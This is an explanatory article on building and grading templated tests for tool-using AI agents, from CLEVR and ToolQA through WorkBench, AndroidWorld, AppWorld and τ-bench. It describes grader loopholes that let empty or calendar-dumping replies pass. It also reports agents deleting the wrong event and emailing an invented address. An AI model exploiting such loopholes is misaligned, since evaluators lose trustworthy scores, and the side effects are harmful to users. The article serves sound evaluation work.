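# Testing tool-using AI agents with task templates and programmed solution paths

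## What a templated task is and how a program grades it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a request by calling tools step by step and reading what they return. To move a dental appointment, for example, an agent might look up the appointment, search the week for a free afternoon, change the booking and report back to its user. Developers and outside evaluators test agents by giving them many such requests and counting how many they complete. Templated testing is a way to both write the requests and grade the attempts. An evaluator writes a request with a blank in it, fills the blank many times, and has a program compute the correct result for each filling. The idea comes from question answering, where researchers were already pairing question templates with small programs in the 2010s.

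### Agents, tools and the trouble with grading

A tool is a program outside the model that the model can run, such as a web search, a database query or a calendar. The Model Context Protocol, a public specification for connecting language models to such programs, requires every tool to have a name and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool expects. In a tool call, the model gives the tool's name and a value for each argument, and the tool returns a result or an error message. A call often depends on the result of an earlier one. In an online shop, for example, the call that creates a basket returns an identifier, which the model must include in every later call that adds an item to the basket.

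Unlike a chatbot, an agent runs in a loop and chooses its own steps. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and the United States, defines an agent as a system that uses tools, makes decisions in sequence and determines for itself how to accomplish a task. Two agents can therefore reach the same correct result through different calls. An agent's closing message also isn't good evidence of what it did. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

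People can grade a run by reading its record, but this is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, had annotators label every step agents took in 305 desktop computer tasks. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, and the full set took more than 5,000 person-hours. A pass-or-fail verdict takes less time, but people do not always agree on it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected verdicts from nine graduate students on 931 runs of agents operating phones, and pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average. Compliance with a written policy is harder to judge. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two annotators decide whether customer-service agents had followed company policy in 120 conversations. They agreed on 65% of the conversations, and on 74% after meeting to settle their criteria.

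The usual substitute is a model judge, a language model that reads the record and decides whether the agent succeeded. Im compared one with a program that checked the database and the required actions after each of 2,160 conversations. When shown the same conversation twice, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the program on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the program failed. The program also made mistakes, but it matched human labels of whether the agent had handled the request correctly about 82% of the time, compared with about 58% for the judge.

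That judge was a small model from 2025, and using a stronger one helped only partly. In 11 of the conversations that people labelled, the agent made a change that the policy forbade. The small judge passed all 11, and the strongest model Im tried passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

Judges have been more accurate in other settings. In the study of phone agents, Wang and colleagues found that judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of runs, depending on the judge's design and the model behind it. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports substantial agreement between four judges and the majority verdict of three people on 100 runs. The most cautious judge passed only 2 of the 56 runs that the people had failed, but it also failed 12 of the 44 that they had passed. Because accuracy varies this much, an evaluator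 who wants to rely on a judge has to test it in the intended setting by grading a sample of runs by hand.

A program that compares the agent's result with a stored correct one is fast and inexpensive to run, and it always gives the same input the same grade. But someone has to write it, and Wang and colleagues note that such checkers for phone tasks need separate engineering for each task. A template spreads that work over all the tasks made from it.

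### A calendar request from template to grade

The following example is invented. An evaluator wants to know whether agents can find things in a calendar. She writes a query template, which is a request with a named blank, or placeholder, in it:

> When does my next meeting with {person} start? Reply with the date and time only, as YYYY-MM-DD HH:MM.

She allows three values for {person}, all from the user's address book: Ana Ruiz, Ben Okafor and Chen Wei. The test calendar's clock is fixed at 09:00 on Monday 4 May 2026, and the calendar holds three events.

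| Event | Start | With | User's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget review | Tuesday 5 May, 10:00 | Ana Ruiz | accepted |
| Hiring panel | Wednesday 6 May, 15:30 | Ben Okafor | declined |
| Planning | Thursday 7 May, 14:00 | Ana Ruiz, Ben Okafor | accepted |

Next she fixes a solution path, the sequence of tool calls that computes the correct result whichever name fills the blank:

1. `find_contact(name = {person})` returns a `contact_id`.
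2. `next_event(attendee = contact_id)` returns the earliest coming event that lists this contact, with its start time.

The first call takes its argument from the placeholder, and the second uses the first call's result. The same rule applies in a real system, *LAM SIMULATOR* (Hoang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where every argument comes from either a placeholder or the result of an earlier call.

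A program now puts "Ana Ruiz" into the blank, which produces an instance, or one concrete task. The program then runs the path. `find_contact` returns the identifier c17, and `next_event` with c17 returns the budget review, whose start time, the string "2026-05-05 10:00", is the answer key.

The agent receives the filled-in request and a fresh copy of the calendar, but not the path or the key. One of its tools, `list_events`, returns every event between two dates. The agent calls it for 4 to 8 May, reads the three events, picks the earliest one with Ana Ruiz and replies "2026-05-05 10:00". The grader compares this reply with the key and records a pass because the two strings are identical.

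The agent used neither of the tools in the solution path, and the grade does not depend on them. Hoang and colleagues often give the agent different tools from those that computed the answer key, so that it has to find its own solution.

### The method in general terms

A template has three parts: a wording *u*, a set *V* of permitted values and a solution path *p*. Choosing a value *v* from *V* turns the wording into a request, *u*(*v*), and the path into a definite sequence of calls, *p*(*v*). Let *s* stand for the data before anyone has touched them. The answer key *k* is then

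*k* = the result of running *p*(*v*) on *s*.

The agent gets *u*(*v*), its tools and a copy of *s*, and produces a result *r*. It passes if *r* matches *k*. The result can be a final answer, as in the calendar example, or the final state of the data if the request was to change something.

Because the key is a function of *v* and *s*, the evaluator can swap in another calendar and recompute every key without labelling by hand. A second placeholder makes *v* a pair of values, so 40 colleagues and 5 weekdays give up to 200 instances for each starting calendar. All 200 might still require the same two tools, so adding instances does not necessarily increase coverage. Coverage is how much of the important range of tool use a set of tasks exercises.

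### What a pass takes for granted

A grade of this kind rests on three assumptions:

- The wording *u*(*v*) asks for what *p*(*v*) computes.
- The value *v* makes a possible and non-trivial task in *s*.
- The comparison accepts all correct results and no others.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide such problems into two kinds. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that a positive grade indicates success. Here, "validity" alone covers both, so a valid task can be done as worded and has a grader that passes correct work and fails incorrect work. The small calendar example can fail in each of these ways.

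The wording of a request can fail to match its solution path. Ben Okafor's earliest coming event is the hiring panel on Wednesday, so the path returns 2026-05-06 15:30, but the user has declined that event. An agent that notices this and replies with Thursday's planning meeting fails, even though it has given the answer most users would want. The tool works as designed, returning the earliest event that lists the contact. For Ana Ruiz, that event is also the user's next meeting, but for Ben Okafor it isn't. Rewording can cause the same mismatch. If a language model rephrases the filled-in request for variety and turns "next meeting" into "next one-to-one", it changes the question without changing the path.

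Running the solution path again will not expose the error, because the answer key is the path's own output and the path passes automatically. Anthropic advises evaluators to create a reference solution for each task, a known working output that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is solvable. A solution path resembles a reference solution, but a successful run shows only that the calls go through. Someone still has to check the path against the task's wording, preferably for several values. Anthropic also says that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task, and they might not in the Ben Okafor case.

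The value "Chen Wei" causes grading errors because Chen Wei has no upcoming meeting. `next_event` returns nothing, so the program stores an empty key. An agent that correctly replies "You have no meeting with Chen Wei" fails, while an agent that does no work and returns an empty reply passes. Other values can make a task impossible. If the evaluator had allowed first names and the address book held two Anas, the request would have had no single right answer.

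No list of names is safe for every calendar, because whether a name works depends on the data as much as on the name. Chen Wei would be a good choice if the calendar contained a matching meeting. The clock is also part of the data. If it were running, every answer key would be empty by Friday 8 May. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when a benchmark is released.

The comparison can fail a correct reply or pass a wrong one. Suppose the evaluator had left the sentence about format out of her template. "Tuesday at 10 a.m." would then be a correct reply for Ana Ruiz, but a strict string comparison would fail it. If she loosened the grader to look only for "10:00" somewhere in the reply, it would pass an agent that pastes the entire calendar into its answer, or one that replies "not at 10:00". Zhu and colleagues include both loopholes in their checks on this looser matching.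 They also count a departure from a stated format as a genuine failure, so keeping the format sentence is probably the simplest fix.

### Four ways to grade

The calendar example uses answer match, which compares the agent's final answer with the answer key. This suits questions.

A state check suits requests that change something, because it compares the data after the agent has finished with the correct result. For "Cancel my next meeting with {person}", the grader could run the solution path on one copy of the calendar, let the agent work on another and compare the two. On the original question, a state check alone could not distinguish a correct run from an agent that does nothing, because both leave the calendar unchanged. The comparison can also reject a correct result when several end states are right. "Book half an hour with {person} this week" may have a dozen good solutions, and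 one run of the path produces only one of them.

Path match compares the agent's tool calls with the solution path. In the strict version, which Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* calls exact match, the agent must make the same calls in the same order. LangChain, which publishes software for testing agents, recommends comparison with a fixed reference for well-defined workflows, where the evaluator knows which tools the agent should call and in what order. In other tasks, path match can fail an agent that did the work correctly, such as the one that found Ana Ruiz's meeting through `list_events`. *EnvFactory* (2026) explains that even agents that use the expected tools can differ harmlessly, because they may make read-only calls in another order or choose a different value for an argument such as a limit on the number of results. *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same objection to any grader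 that uses a single reference path.

A model judge can work with or without an answer key, and it is the fallback when no sequence of calls could compute the result. For the task "Write to {person} and politely postpone our next meeting", a program can check whether the event moved but not whether the message was polite. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading creates pressure towards whatever a machine can readily score. An evaluator with only answer matching and state checks will tend to write the question about the start time and leave out the polite message.

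## 2015 to 2023: question templates paired with programs that compute the answer

In the 2010s, some researchers paired questions with programs that computed the answers. They needed thousands of questions with known answers for systems that read text or looked at pictures, and writing them by hand was slow. In 2015 Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook released bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks built on a simulated world. A program moved characters between rooms, had them pick up and put down objects, and described each event in a short sentence. It then generated a question, such as where the milk was. Because the program had tracked every object, it could look up the answer.

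The language of such questions is monotonous. Yushi Wang, Jonathan Berant and Percy Liang addressed this problem in "Building a Semantic Parser Overnight", also from 2015. A semantic parser turns a question into a database query. To train one, researchers would normally collect questions from people and then have experts write the matching queries. Wang, Berant and Liang instead used a grammar to generate each query together with a stiff English version of it, such as "article that has the largest publication date". Paid workers then reworded the English into something a person might ask, such as "what is the newest published article?" Since each question was written from an existing query, nobody had to work out the matching query afterwards.

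### CLEVR: one program, several wordings, many scenes

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to pictures. It has 100,000 computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and about a million questions about them. Because a program made the images, it could also list every object in each one, with its size, colour, material and position.

The questions come from 90 families. Each family has one program with blanks in it and, on average, four wordings with the same blanks, so it is a solution path with several query templates attached. One wording is "How many <C> <M> things are there?", where C is a colour and M a material. Putting "red" in the first blank and nothing in the second gives "How many red things are there?" and this program:

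`count(filter_color(red, scene()))`

The program takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. Running it on the object list gives the answer key.

Many ways of filling a template's blanks produce bad questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, and Johnson and colleagues call such a question ill-posed. If the scene has only one cube, the question is degenerate, because a system can answer it while ignoring the sphere. The programs catch ill-posed questions with a function called `unique`, which raises an error unless it receives exactly one object. Trying every combination of values would take too long, so the generator fills one blank at a time and abandons a partial combination as soon as the scene rules it out. If a scene has no spheres, for instance, the generator doesn't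 try values for an object to the right of one.

The generator also had to avoid skewed answers, because if most questions with a certain wording have the answer "yes", a system can do well without looking at the picture. It therefore rejected some questions so that the answers within each family came out roughly equally often. To check this, Johnson and colleagues trained a model on the questions alone. It scored about 12.5% on questions about an object's colour, the same as guessing among eight colours. On questions about whether an object exists, it scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably because long descriptions such as "large red cube" fit fewer objects than short ones, so longer questions more often have the answer "no". On counting questions the model scored 42%, because the generator could only make the counts more even, not completely even.

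Experiments on CLEVR also gave early evidence that the length of a program can be a poor measure of a question's difficulty. In a scene with two cubes, both brown, the program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" has to find the cylinder, then the objects behind it, then the cube among them. A system that finds either cube gets the same answer. Johnson and colleagues computed the shortest program that would still give the right answer for each question and scene. Models made more errors as this shortest program grew, but the length of the original program made no clear difference. The number of calls in a solution path can likewise overstate the work a task requires.

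Success on generated questions carried over only partly to questions written by people. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) had paid workers make up their own questions about CLEVR images, and told them to try to stump a smart robot. The workers saw CLEVR questions first and could only write questions whose answers CLEVR allows. Three other workers then answered each question, and the researchers discarded any question that most of the three got wrong. A model that scored 95.4% on CLEVR's generated questions scored 54.0% on the human-written ones. Further training on human-written questions raised that score to 66.6%.

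Some of the gap came from vocabulary, but some questions needed operations that CLEVR's programs lack, such as finding the one object with a unique shape. People also used "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR, which defines them by a fixed geometric rule because its designers found it difficult to generate questions that matched ordinary usage. Later systems narrowed the gap, and *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) reports a considerable improvement over the 2017 model when both learned from few example programs. Still, a 41-point drop on the same pictures, with the same permitted answers, shows how much a score can depend on how the templates phrase questions.

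### ToolQA: the method reaches language models with tools

By 2023 language models could call search engines, calculators and databases, but a model might already know the answer to a test question without using a tool, a problem that CLEVR did not have. If a model with a search tool correctly names the capital of France, its answer doesn't show whether it can search. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed the questions in *ToolQA* to be answerable only by using tools.

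They began with the data. They looked for sources that were too recent, too detailed or too private for a model to have memorised, and that still held everything needed for an answer. Seven of their eight sources are bodies of reference data:

- about 4.1 million flight records from 2022 and 2023
- daily coffee prices
- Yelp's business listings
- Airbnb's listings for New York
- a citation network of computer science papers
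- a collection of machine-learning papers
- a set of personal diaries

For the fictional diaries, ChatGPT invented names and events, and a program combined them at random, so no model could have seen the entries before. The eighth source is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers took problems from it that ChatGPT had got wrong.

Zhuang and colleagues next split the work of writing templates between ChatGPT and people. They chose this over having experts write every question, which would have been slow, and over having a language model write them all, which would have produced questions that were unanswerable or too easy. ChatGPT read samples of the data and proposed templates, and people kept those whose questions a model could not answer from memory but could answer from the data. A program then filled the placeholders with values sampled from the data.

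One template reads "Did the flight from {Origin} to {Dest} on {Date} get canceled or diverted?" The program drew LAX (Los Angeles), MDW (Chicago Midway) and 01/09/22, which in American order is 9 January 2022. To compute the answer key, the researchers had written an operator, a small Python function, to match each tool, and had joined operators into a "tool chain" for each template. This chain is the template's solution path. For the flight question it has three steps:

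1. The database loader opens the flight table, whose columns include `FlightDate`, `Origin`, `Dest`, `Cancelled` and `Diverted`.
2. The data filter keeps the rows whose origin is LAX, whose destination is MDW and whose date is 9 January 2022.
3. The get-value operator reads the `Cancelled` and `Diverted` entries in what remains. If either is true the answer is yes, and otherwise it is no.

The program already has the three values because it put them into the question. An agent has to extract them from the question, choose the flight table from the available sources, and find out how the table formats dates. It can use tools that mirror the operators, or query the table in SQL, a database language. Its answer is graded by whether it matches the answer key after a program puts both into the same format.

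In the example, "the flight" is ambiguous if two rows pass the filter, which can happen because airlines can fly a route several times a day. CLEVR's `unique` function would have caught this. The flight templates in Zhuang and colleagues' published list avoid the problem by including the airline and flight number.

ToolQA has 13 tools and 1,530 questions. Most of the 800 easy questions require a single piece of information. Of these 800, 700 come from 55 templates, and the other 100 are the arithmetic problems, which have no templates. The 730 hard questions come from 62 templates and require the agent to combine several records. For example, to answer "What percentage of the flights from {ORIGIN} were delayed on {FLIGHTDATE}?", the agent must count two groups of flights and divide. A template produced about 12 questions on average, but one produced all 100 easy questions about machine-learning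 papers.

Zhuang and colleagues tested ChatGPT without tools and three agents that used tools. Chameleon plans its tool calls in advance and cannot revise the plan when a call fails. ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling a tool, and reads each result before choosing the next step.

| System | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no tools | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| ChatGPT, no tools, with a prompt to think step by step | 5.1% | 1.4% |
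| Chameleon | 10.6% | 1.9% |
| ReAct with GPT-3 | 43.1% | 5.1% |
| ReAct with GPT-3.5 | 36.8% | 8.2% |

These scores come from 2023 models and are a poor guide to current ones, but the errors are more informative. Nearly half of the failures of ReAct with GPT-3.5 involved a tool call with wrong arguments. The agent also confused the sources, often searching the diaries when a question about flights or coffee prices mentioned a date.

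Some of ToolQA's difficulty came from its tools. Su, Long and colleagues (2026) reused its 1,430 templated questions in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* and documented several pitfalls. The data filter compares numbers as text, so it can get "greater than" wrong. The flight table stores 21:43 as 2143.0. The diary search returns only three passages, yet one hard template asks how many events took place on a given day, and for one of the dates the answer is 24. An agent can still find the answer by reading the whole file with Python, but it has to realise that the diary search won't return enough passages.

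Su and colleagues wrote guides that explain such details, one for each source and level of difficulty. The open model Qwen3-235B answered 52.3% of the questions with the right guide and 36.4% without one. The guides drew on ToolQA's own templates, so they revealed more than a normal manual would. Even so, the difference suggests that unfamiliarity with ToolQA's particular tools accounts for a fair part of a low score.

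### What a no-tool score proves

Running the same questions without tools takes little effort and needs no new labels. It is worth doing because the tools may turn out not to help. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (2023), models without tools performed about as well as models with them. One possible explanation the paper gives is that the models with tools often didn't use them. A high score on questions that models answer just as well without tools is not evidence of skill with tools.

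ToolQA's scores support a stronger conclusion, that the agent found many of its answers by using tools. The fairest comparison is between ChatGPT without tools and ReAct with GPT-3.5, because both ran on the same model. They scored 5.6% and 36.8% on the easy questions, so at least 31.2% of those questions were ones that the agent answered correctly and the model alone did not. Memory and lucky guesses can't easily account for a gap that large. The agent also received eight worked examples of tool use, but these showed how to do things like filter a table and didn't contain the answers to the test questions.

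Most of the remaining 5.6% comes from two sources. ChatGPT scored 26% on the arithmetic problems, although the researchers had picked them from its own earlier mistakes, so a model can evidently answer some questions it has failed before. Without the arithmetic problems, the average falls to 2.7%. ChatGPT also scored 15% on the easy Yelp questions. One of the 11 Yelp templates asks for a business's postal code and includes that code in the question, which may explain part of the score.

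When a model without tools scores low on a test, an agent that passes with tools probably passed because of them. The low score cannot show that the questions are valid, because the model without tools will also fail any question that is impossible or has a wrong answer key. Even a badly broken test would therefore produce the low no-tool score that a good test should have.

The result also depends on which model is tested. ToolQA's flight records were new to the models of 2023, but the records, questions and answers are all public. A later model trained on them could recall answers that an earlier model had to look up, so an evaluator has to repeat the no-tool run for every new model. This includes questions about the fictional diaries, which models could have trained on once ToolQA was released.

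Guessing needs a separate check. Most flights are neither cancelled nor diverted, so a system that always answered "no" would probably do well on the LAX template. ChatGPT's 2% on flight questions doesn't rule this out, because a model that says it has no access to flight data fails questions that always answering "no" would pass. CLEVR tested for guessing better, by training a model to exploit any clues in the questions and by scoring the rule of always giving the most common answer. ToolQA takes its values straight from the data without balancing the answers, and such sampling can bias a test in other ways too.

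### ToolBench: thousands of real interfaces and no answer key

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, wanted to teach openly available models to use a wide range of real software. They built ToolBench, a large collection of requests for training and testing. Its tools come from RapidAPI, an online marketplace of application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call another. The researchers gathered 53,190 APIs, discarded the unreliable ones and kept 16,464, in 49 categories from weather to finance.

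ToolBench used ChatGPT instead of templates to write its requests. A program picked a few APIs, usually related ones, and gave ChatGPT their documentation and three examples written by people. ChatGPT then wrote requests that would need those APIs. For each of the nearly 200,000 requests, ChatGPT searched for a series of calls that would fulfil it, backing up and trying another branch when it got stuck. The researchers kept 126,486 successful attempts as training data. They call each one a solution path, but it records one attempt at one request, and nobody had independently confirmed that it was right.

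Qin and colleagues argue that it was infeasible to fix a correct path for each test request, because APIs change and the number of possible routes is unlimited. Answers change too, since a live weather service gives a different forecast tomorrow. The amount of work was another good reason not to fix paths. ToolQA needed people to select 117 templates and write a tool chain for each, with only 13 tools, and doing the same for 16,464 APIs would have been an enormous job. ToolQA kept its answers valid by freezing its data, which meant giving up live services. Its 13 simple Python functions are therefore little help to an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar, badly documented, real interfaces.

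ToolBench had no answer key, so it used ChatGPT as the judge. The pass rate was the share of requests that ChatGPT judged the agent to have fulfilled, and the win rate was how often ChatGPT preferred the agent's attempt to another. Qin and colleagues found that ChatGPT agreed with people 87.1% of the time on whether a request was fulfilled and 80.3% of the time on which attempt was better.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, repeated the original tests of four methods some months later, and all four got noticeably lower pass rates. One cause was the marketplace, where only 44.4% of the API calls they tried succeeded. Some services had gone offline, and others refused access.

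The judge was a second cause. Before grading an answer, it classified the task as solvable or unsolvable, and the agent passed by default if the task was classified as unsolvable. Guo and colleagues ran two versions of an agent, both using the same underlying model, three times each on the same 200 tasks. One version reasoned straight through, and the other could back up and search.

| Run | Tasks judged solvable | Answers judged successful | Pass rate |
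|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through, first | 168 | 19 | 33.0% |
| Straight through, second | 165 | 16 | 31.5% |
| Straight through, third | 151 | 20 | 37.5% |
| With search, first | 116 | 17 | 50.5% |
| With search, second | 122 | 20 | 46.5% |
| With search, third | 132 | 22 | 55.0% |

The second column should be constant because the tasks were identical, but it ranges from 116 to 168. The third column hardly changes. Based on the answers alone, searching made almost no difference, and both versions succeeded on roughly a tenth of the tasks. The advantage of about 17 points in the average pass rate came mainly from changes in which tasks the judge classified as solvable, even though the judge's agreement with people was 87.1%.

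Guo and colleagues partly repaired the test. They stored the results of earlier API calls so that repeated calls would return the same result, and had a language model imitate services that no longer responded. They used votes from three models to decide which tasks were solvable, which cut the test from 1,100 tasks to 765, and switched to a stronger model for grading. After these changes, repeated gradings usually differed by only a point or two. The grading was more stable, but it could still be wrong, and some of the interfaces were now simulated rather than real.

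The lack of templates also hurt the quality of the training data. *Quality Matters* (2024) ran automated checks on ToolBench's training set and found problems with the arguments of tool calls in over a third of the examples. A template largely prevents one form of this error because it puts the same value in the request and the solution path, whereas a model that writes the request and then works out the calls separately can use values that don't match.

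*ToolGate* noted in January 2026 that ToolBench was still widely used. ToolBench's collection of interfaces has also been useful apart from its scoring. LAM SIMULATOR reused some of the tools and added query templates with computed answer keys, which the tools had lacked.

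## 2024: grading the changed data instead of the answer

A program can grade a ToolQA question by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one, but a request to cancel a meeting has no such answer to compare. In 2024, several research groups used state checks to grade such requests, inspecting the data after the agent had finished.

Path match was the obvious alternative, since an evaluator usually knows which tool calls should do the job. Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *WorkBench*, give an example in which it fails an agent that did the work correctly. A user asks: "Make a task on the Front end board for Sam to improve conversion." The expected path is a single call:

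`create_task(name="improve conversion", board="Front end", assigned_to="Sam")`

The agent writes "Front End", with a capital E. The tool returns an error mentioning an existing board called "Front end", and the agent repeats the call with the right spelling. Strict path match fails this run because the agent made two calls instead of one. But the first call changed nothing, so the project database ends up with exactly the task the user wanted, and a state check passes the run.

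### WorkBench pairs every template with a function

WorkBench simulates an office with five databases: a calendar of 300 events, 500 emails, 500 visits to a website, 200 customer records and 300 project tasks. Agents read and change these through 26 tools, some with awkward limits. The calendar search, for example, returns at most five events.

Styles and colleagues wrote 69 query templates, and a program made ten instances of each, for 690 tasks. Forty-eight templates need tools from only one area, such as email, and 21 need tools from several. Each template comes in three wordings. For example, one variant of "Cancel all future meetings with {name}" first mentions that the person is leaving the company.

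Every template also has a function that computes the changes a correct run would make. For a request to cancel the next meeting with Nadia, the correct change is `delete_event(event_id=00000035)`. The function serves as a solution path, and the databases after this deletion are the answer key.

A function can be simple even when its task is complex. One request asks the agent to check whether page views fell by more than 10% in the past week. If they did, the agent must book a meeting with Sam in the earliest free slot tomorrow. If they didn't, it must email Sam a set sentence. The function needs only one comparison and one search for a gap in the calendar, while the agent has to find and combine tools for analytics, calendar and email. The longest tasks take 12 actions, not counting look-ups.

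When the agent finishes, the grader compares all five databases with the answer key, including any that the task did not involve. The key *k* and the agent's result *r* are now both states of the data, like the starting data *s*, so a run can end in three ways:

- If *r* = *k*, the agent passes.
- If *r* = *s* but *k* is different, the agent fails without having changed anything.
- If *r* differs from both *s* and *k*, the agent fails and has also left the data in a wrong state, which Styles and colleagues call a side effect.

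In 122 of the 690 tasks, the correct outcome is no change. For example, a user might ask the agent to schedule a catch-up with Akira if the two haven't met in the past week, but they have. In these tasks *k* = *s*, so an agent that does nothing passes. Later audits discussed this weakness.

The best agent in 2024, which ran on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. With only the tools relevant to each task, it completed 49%. Its most common error was leaving out the keyword that triggers a tool call, and letting it retry up to five times when this happened also raised the score from 43% to 49%. These figures are outdated, and scores for current models appear below with the benchmark's 2026 revision.

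### Side effects as a second measure

Two agents with the same pass rate can differ in how much trouble their failures cause. When asked to cancel the meetings on Tuesday, the GPT-4 agent once searched the wrong date, found nothing and stopped. When asked to cancel the next meeting with Nadia, it deleted a different event. When asked to forward emails to Fatima, it made up an address for her and sent them there. All three count as failures in the pass rate, but only the last two had side effects.

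Styles and colleagues report the share of tasks with side effects in each category: 54% for analytics, 29% for tasks that combine several areas, 22% for the calendar, and between 4% and 6% for email, customer records and project tasks. The average, weighted by the number of tasks, is about 24%, which means that roughly two in five of the agent's failures left wrong data behind.

However, this rate doesn't measure harm. Analytics has the highest rate because the agent often plotted a chart for the wrong period, which is probably much less serious than emailing the wrong person. The definition also covers unfinished work. On "Cancel all future meetings with Sam", the agent sometimes cancelled only the meetings that its limited search returned. The user had asked for all of those cancellations, but the run counts as a side effect because the calendar matched neither *s* nor *k*.

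### Checks that hold for every value

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combined templates with checks on changed data a year before WorkBench. It used working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store. Annotators wrote requests with placeholders, such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", and chose values to fill them. The 241 templates produced 812 tasks.

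WebArena has no solution paths. Two annotators found the answer to each question by hand, and a third decided when they disagreed. The grader then uses one of three tests. The agent's answer must be identical to the key, contain it, or have the same meaning according to GPT-4. The third test is for answers such as travel times, where "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" are both right.

For tasks that change data, a short program finds the relevant content and checks it for certain text. One task is to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The program finds the newest post and checks that its web address contains "/f/nyc", the forum's New York section, and that its text contains "a car in NYC".

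This check works for only one instance. If an evaluator changed New York to Boston in the request, the check would still look for New York. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) avoids this problem by giving the check the same values as the request. The benchmark has 116 templates for 20 apps on a simulated Android phone, and a random number generator fills the placeholders at the start of each run. The generator produces the same values whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed, so another evaluator can reproduce a run exactly.

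In one template, the agent has to create a calendar event with a given date, time, title, description and length. The program generates these values, writes them into the request and passes them to a check called `event_exists`, which searches the stored data for a matching event. The designers can't inspect every instance, so the check has to be right for values they haven't seen. Rawles and colleagues note that writing such a check takes significantly more effort than generating the values.

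They made it feasible by fixing the version of each app and setting the clock to the same minute in October 2023 before every task. Most checks read the files, settings and databases where the apps keep their data, so one check for whether a file exists can work for several apps. Where this is impractical, as in a task to set a timer without starting it, the check reads the screen instead.

Generating fresh values also shows how much a score depends on them. The best AndroidWorld agent of 2024 scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% with three different seeds. On some tasks it failed every time with one fixed seed but succeeded fairly often when the values varied. Agents have improved a great deal since then. *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.9% for an agent that runs on Gemini 3 Flash.

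### Checking that nothing else has changed

WebArena's check on the New York post would pass an agent that had first posted the same question in five other sections of the forum. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, uses two terms from software engineering to describe a complete check. The postcondition requires the requested change to be present, and the frame condition requires everything else to be unchanged. WorkBench checks both conditions at once by comparing all the data with the correct final state, which works only if there is exactly one such state.

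AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, uses a set of tests instead. It simulates nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. AppWorld has 750 tasks from 250 "scenarios", its name for query templates, according to *ProST* (2025). Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, count 244 scenarios with three tasks each, 732 in total, and 457 functions that an agent can call.

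Each scenario has a generator program, which Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, describe as having three components:

- The set-up chooses a user, fills the placeholders and modifies a copy of the basic data as the task requires.
- The evaluation is a list of tests that compare the data before and after the run. They look for all the expected changes and for any unexpected ones.
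- The solution is a program that carries out the task and has to pass the tests.

CLEVR's generator threw away values that did not suit a picture, but AppWorld's set-up can change the data to suit the values. For example, if a task is about returning a shirt, the set-up can add a shirt to the user's order history.

Writing the solution and the tests separately also helps catch mistakes, a check that WorkBench's single function lacks. A bug in either will often make them disagree, and the designers can then investigate. They won't disagree if both rest on the same misreading of the request.

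Tests can accept several correct final states and still catch unwanted changes to the rest of the data, but someone has to anticipate what might go wrong. Abrich found that the checks in AppWorld and in WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, caught unrequested changes less reliably than they caught missing or wrong work.

AppWorld reports the share of tasks an agent completes and a stricter score, the share of scenarios in which it completes every instance. Chen and colleagues report that an agent on GPT-5.5 scored 85.3% on the first measure and 70.6% on the second. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6% of the lightly adapted AppWorld tasks that Lia and Roy Dipta used as their baseline.

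### Replaying the correct actions

In customer service, the request emerges over a conversation, and two good conversations can look very different. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. The agent has database tools and a written company policy. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

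People wrote each of these tasks without templates, and listed the calls that change the database in a correct run. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that these calls, run in sequence, produce the target state, which the grader compares with the state the agent leaves. The list is in effect a solution path for a single task, without the look-ups. The evaluator doesn't have to describe the final database by hand, because the tools' own code computes how each call affects orders and payments.

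In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. Her instructions add that if she can do only one of the two, she prefers the one that saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The correct run makes one change, which is to return the bottle, and tells her the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

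*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>

where the first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. Otherwise the factor is 0, so the agent has to satisfy both conditions.

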